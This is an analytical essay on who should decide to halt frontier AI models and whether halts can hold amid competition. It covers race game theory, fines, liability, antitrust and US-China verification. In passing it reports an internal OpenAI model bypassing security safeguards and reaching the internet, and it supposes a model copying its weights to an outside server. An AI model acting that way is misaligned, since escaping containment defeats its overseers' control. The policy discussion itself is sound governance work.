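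Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. After the criticism, an Anthropic executive said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would slow progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei favours waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help build its successors, and would let the government block internal training as well as release.

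These principles go well beyond the leaked draft, which covered release and use. They are still an early outline, and much would depend on the standard of proof. Under the leaked draft's standard, the government could rarely use a power over training, because officials can seldom show in court that an unfinished model poses an imminent risk.

### Weighing the candidates

A good decider would understand the model, have nothing to gain from the answer, act in time, and have the right to decide on behalf of the people at risk. No institution does well on all four:

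| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Best | Poor | Minutes to days | Weak, because outsiders bear much of the risk |
| Regulator | Depends on its staff and on what companies must disclose | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Hours to weeks, with emergency powers | Good, if a legislature has set the criteria |
| Court | Limited to what the two sides present | Best | Days to years | Good for protecting rights, weaker for choosing an acceptable risk |
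| Independent panel | Good, with inside access | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Days to weeks | Weak on its own |
| Legislature | Poor on individual models | Mixed, because companies lobby it | Months to years | Best |

Karpf objects to leaving the pace of AI to the chief executive of a company that is winning the race. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. The delays Anthropic announced in November are slight evidence against the claim that all of the proposals benefit it, since they probably hurt the company. But Amodei can end the delays whenever he likes, and Karpf objects to him having that power.

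Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent unless the government requires companies to accept them. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000, so evaluators who earn much less will eventually apply for one.

The usual reply is that governments lack the expertise to decide. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that requiring assessment before release is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The problem is worse because Karpf's argument about salaries also applies to government evaluators, who can leave for companies that pay several times as much.

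Still, a regulator doesn't need to know as much as the company if the company has to prove its case. The FDA, for example, only needs enough specialists to find the gaps in a drug company's evidence. The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so having the government assess them itself could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of evaluators. Five teams of 30 people, at $500,000 per person, would cost $75 million a year. That is a small sum for the federal government, although it would need permission to pay such salaries.

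The case for letting a regulator decide is therefore stronger than the case for leaving the decision to the company, at least for a model that could seriously harm outsiders. But the company should still have to stop without waiting for an order when its own alarms go off. If a model starts copying its weights to an outside server at night, the company's engineers can cut the connection within minutes, while the Commerce Secretary could perhaps sign an order by morning and a court might take a week.

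A regulator would also need protection from politics. The Secretary could halt one company's model because the president disliked its chief executive, and ignore a more dangerous model from a friendlier company. An independent panel could make both abuses harder. If the panel found a serious danger, the Secretary would have to order a short halt or publish reasons for refusing. If it found none, any halt would end within days unless a court agreed to extend it. The regulator could choose the panel's members and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers, so that no company could hire the most lenient reviewers.

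Congress would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators would have checked whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable test, but it leaves private evaluators to decide how many deaths a faster cure for cancer is worth. They are no better qualified than anyone else to make that judgment, and voters cannot remove them if they make it badly.

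## Whether a halt can hold when rivals keep going

A regulator can order a company to stop, but the order does not bind competitors abroad, and a company that stops voluntarily binds no one else. Developers may therefore keep going even if all of them would prefer that everyone stop.

### Two developers and four outcomes

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to halt or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for Alder and then for Birch, counting both profit and safety:

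| | Birch halts | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch halts, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. Alder does better by racing either way, and so does Birch. They both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

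A large enough penalty for racing makes halting the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. Without a penalty, racing beats halting by exactly 1 in both columns, so any penalty above 1 is enough. A penalty of 1.5, for example, lowers the payoff to 2.5 for racing alone and −0.5 for racing together.

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. If racing alone brings only 2 instead of 4, Alder prefers to halt if Birch halts (3 against 2) but still prefers to race if Birch races (1 against 0). Alder's choice then depends on whether it trusts Birch to halt, and it should halt if it thinks the chance of that is more than 50%. With proof that Birch had halted, Alder would halt too, whereas in the original game it would have raced anyway.

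*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the situation may be less of a dilemma than it looks. It argues that companies and countries overestimate the prize, and that racing makes a disaster more likely and encourages rivals to race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the players race however large the disaster would be, because they would all share it and coming second is so bad for them.

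The two works differ partly over how much a company's own decision affects the danger. The size of a possible disaster gives Alder a reason to halt if Alder's own model might escape, but not if Birch is going to cause the disaster anyway.

### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

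The table applies their formulas to teams with a maximum ability of 2 and an enmity of 1:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

If five teams know nothing about their abilities, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so a team that cuts safety raises its chance of winning but will probably not be the one whose AI goes wrong. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with five teams from 60% to 20% if the teams know nothing, and to about 45% in the other two cases. Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. If ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, having more teams makes it more likely that a strong team will win without needing to take risks.

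A team takes more risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, so knowledge adds to the danger. If every team's ability is public and enmity is 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

This complicates halt rules, which depend on outsiders knowing what companies are doing. But evaluators could confirm that a company has stopped training without revealing how good its models are. The race model also leaves out the possibility of an agreement, so it is more useful for explaining why companies race than for judging whether they can stop.

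*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies that promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. If Alder had to give away half of the 4 it got from racing alone, it would keep 2, and its dilemma with Birch would become a problem of trust.

### Fines and the cost of delay

If a developer ignores a request to withdraw a model, the EU can fine it up to 3% of its yearly turnover, which is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expects a halt to cost more than that may prefer to pay the fine.

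Suppose a company with sales of €20 billion a year expects a new model to add €4 billion a year. A six-week delay would cost it about €460 million in sales, less than the maximum fine of €600 million. An eight-week delay would cost about €615 million, so the company would do better to release the model and pay the fine. If it thought there was only a 50% chance of that fine, it would do better to release the model once the delay reached about four weeks.

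New York's maximum penalty for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident, is $1 million, which is about what the new model would bring in every two hours.

A fine for each day that a company ignores a halt would work better. In this example, a fine above €11 million a day would exceed the model's daily sales however long the halt lasted. The regulator would also have to consider the company's lead, which could be worth far more than a few weeks' sales.

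### Blocked sales and liability

Losing a market can cost a company much more than a fine. A company that earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU would lose nearly seven times the maximum fine if it were excluded for a year. Exclusion also works against a foreign developer that refuses to pay. Drug companies obey halts largely because they fear losing their market. But an AI company can still use a blocked model internally, and a government may hesitate to cut off a model that hospitals and businesses already depend on.

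Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, without requiring a regulator to decide in advance what is dangerous. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable if they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

One reason liability can fail to stop a company from racing is that the company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose racing gives a company worth $1 trillion a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion. If the company values racing at $20 billion, liability will not stop it. Liability is therefore better at preventing limited harms, such as break-ins, than catastrophes.

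### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. OpenAI, by contrast, said that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". That expectation goes further than Anthropic's formal policy, which makes only certain delays depend on what competitors do.

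Such a promise removes the danger of halting alone, which was worth 0 in the first table. If Alder and Birch both make it, and each can see what the other is doing, they will either both halt or both race. But they can also keep their promises by racing forever while each waits for the other to stop. They need to agree on a date or an event when both will halt.

The promise becomes harder to trigger as the number of developers grows. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all five will join is about 59%. Anthropic's conditions require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms and check on each other, so a single refusal by an important rival could release everyone from the promise to stop.

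### Competition law

US competition law could stop the companies from agreeing to halt together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint halt looks very much like that kind of agreement.

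Felstead compares several versions of *Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 plan under which companies stop work when a model fails a safety test. Letting each company decide for itself carries little legal risk because the companies have no agreement. A formal contract to halt together carries the most. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and punishments make a joint halt more reliable, but they also help to prove an agreement between the companies.

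A company cannot count on safety as a defence under the Sherman Act. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the Act's purpose. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic, but a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

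Fear of competition law may also discourage milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

Antitrust law has a good purpose. Without it, four companies could agree to stop releasing better models, save billions on training and keep charging high prices for the old ones. In September Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the EU has no equivalent to offer. It abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only similar protection since then covers sustainability standards.

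US regulators are considering new guidance on cooperation between competitors, but Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to halt at set thresholds. Companies that halt because the law requires it are not conspiring. Unlike a waiver, a law would also bind a developer that refused to sign an agreement.

### What rivals did after agreeing to slow down

By September 2026 the heads of three rival companies had endorsed slowing down. Sam Altman had already discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). When Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Altman agreed with it within a day and promised outside evaluators the same access Anthropic had offered. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman also said the shift towards safety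 would have drawbacks but be worth it (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, Bloomberg, 2026).

The release schedules looked less restrained. On 7 August OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Within five weeks Astra was on sale, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic published the safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown.

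OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training that autumn. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI held back its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Landymore (2026) covered Altman's concern about the pace of AI in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, but Lotz reported no matching delay by OpenAI.

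OpenAI stopped because of security problems, and Anthropic because it wanted better safeguards for its next model. Neither has said it stopped because the other did. Their public support for slowing down may still be useful if the companies face a problem of trust, because each then has a reason to mean what it says and to believe the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the statements would be weak evidence of what either intends, since each company would want its rival to slow down whether or not it planned to do so itself.

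### How investors reacted

Anthropic's share sale had raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% at the opening, and they finished the day up 15.9%. They should have fallen if investors had thought the November delay would be expensive.

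Investors may have decided that a careful company would win more customers or avoid harsher regulation, or they may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. They may also have been reacting to rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company did not confirm the rumours, and some experts dismissed them as exaggerated. Nobody can tell which of these explanations is right.

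The delay also affected a model that Anthropic had not started pre-training, so the company lost no current sales. A halt that withdrew existing products would be a much better test of investors' patience. The US government imposed such a halt in June, but Anthropic's shares were not yet trading publicly.

### How much of a lead there is over China

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to close it during a halt. If these estimates are right, a six-week halt by every American company would use up about a ninth of that year. China can catch up faster on particular skills. GLM-5.3, for example, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws within eight months.

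Amodei has said, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Restricting exports of advanced chips, which Amodei supports, helps protect the US lead during an American halt. It may also make a joint halt harder to negotiate, because China has less reason to accept a freeze while it is behind and short of chips.

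The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step towards cooperation. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents, and kept chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi then ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments did announce an incident channel and a continuing dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

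On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. A hotline would let one government warn the other that a model had escaped, but would not oblige either to stop anything. The talks on assessment could eventually matter more, because two countries that test models in the same way could agree on a common trigger for a halt.

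### A verified limit on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs. Inspectors would track chips and check how they were being used, and each country would ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

The numbers for Alder and Birch show what inspectors would have to achieve. Suppose Alder and Birch are now two countries and each number is the benefit for one month. A country that secretly races while the other halts gains an extra 1 each month. Once the other country finds out, both race, and the cheat gets 1 a month instead of the 3 it would get if both halted. Six months of cheating would gain 6, but three months of open racing would cancel that gain.

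This is a good deterrent unless six months is long enough to win the race. Inspectors have to discover cheating well before it gives anyone a decisive lead, and they have less time if AI is speeding up its own development.

Nuclear testing provides a partial precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in 1958 without a treaty. The arrangement lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which were fairly easy to detect. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections.

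An AI agreement would probably also begin with what inspectors can see, such as very large pre-training runs. Reinforcement learning and research into better methods would be harder to include, although they may be just as dangerous. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, whereas checking a training run requires much more cooperation from the country doing it.

### Whether one developer's halt lowers the total risk

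Felstead thinks a halt by one company would accomplish little. Anthropic has said that such a halt "would change who the front-runner is" and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

The Armstrong model partly supports this. With five teams that all know each other's abilities, and the same settings as in the earlier table, the chance of disaster is 67%. If the leader drops out, the chance stays at 67% on average, because the new leader has a rival just as close behind. If the second-place team drops out instead, the leader's advantage doubles on average, so it can take more precautions, and the chance of disaster falls to about 38%. In this model, a halt by the runner-up is therefore far more useful than a halt by the leader. However, much of the pressure to halt falls on the leader. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the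 day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors.

But in this model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, any developer can lose control of an AI system, so a halt by one of them reduces the overall danger unless its rivals respond by taking more risks.

The model also treats each team's ability as fixed, whereas real companies learn from whoever is ahead. Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the whole field. If so, a halt by the leader would also slow its followers, though probably by less. The halted company could use the time to develop safeguards that its rivals might copy.

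The case for halting alone is strongest if the danger comes from the company's own models and the halt is short. A company that stops for six weeks to fix a security weakness removes a real risk, and few rivals could overtake it in that time. The case is much weaker if the danger is misuse that rivals' models also allow. If the leading company stopped alone for a year, a rival would probably take the lead, and the effect on total risk would depend heavily on how careful that rival was.
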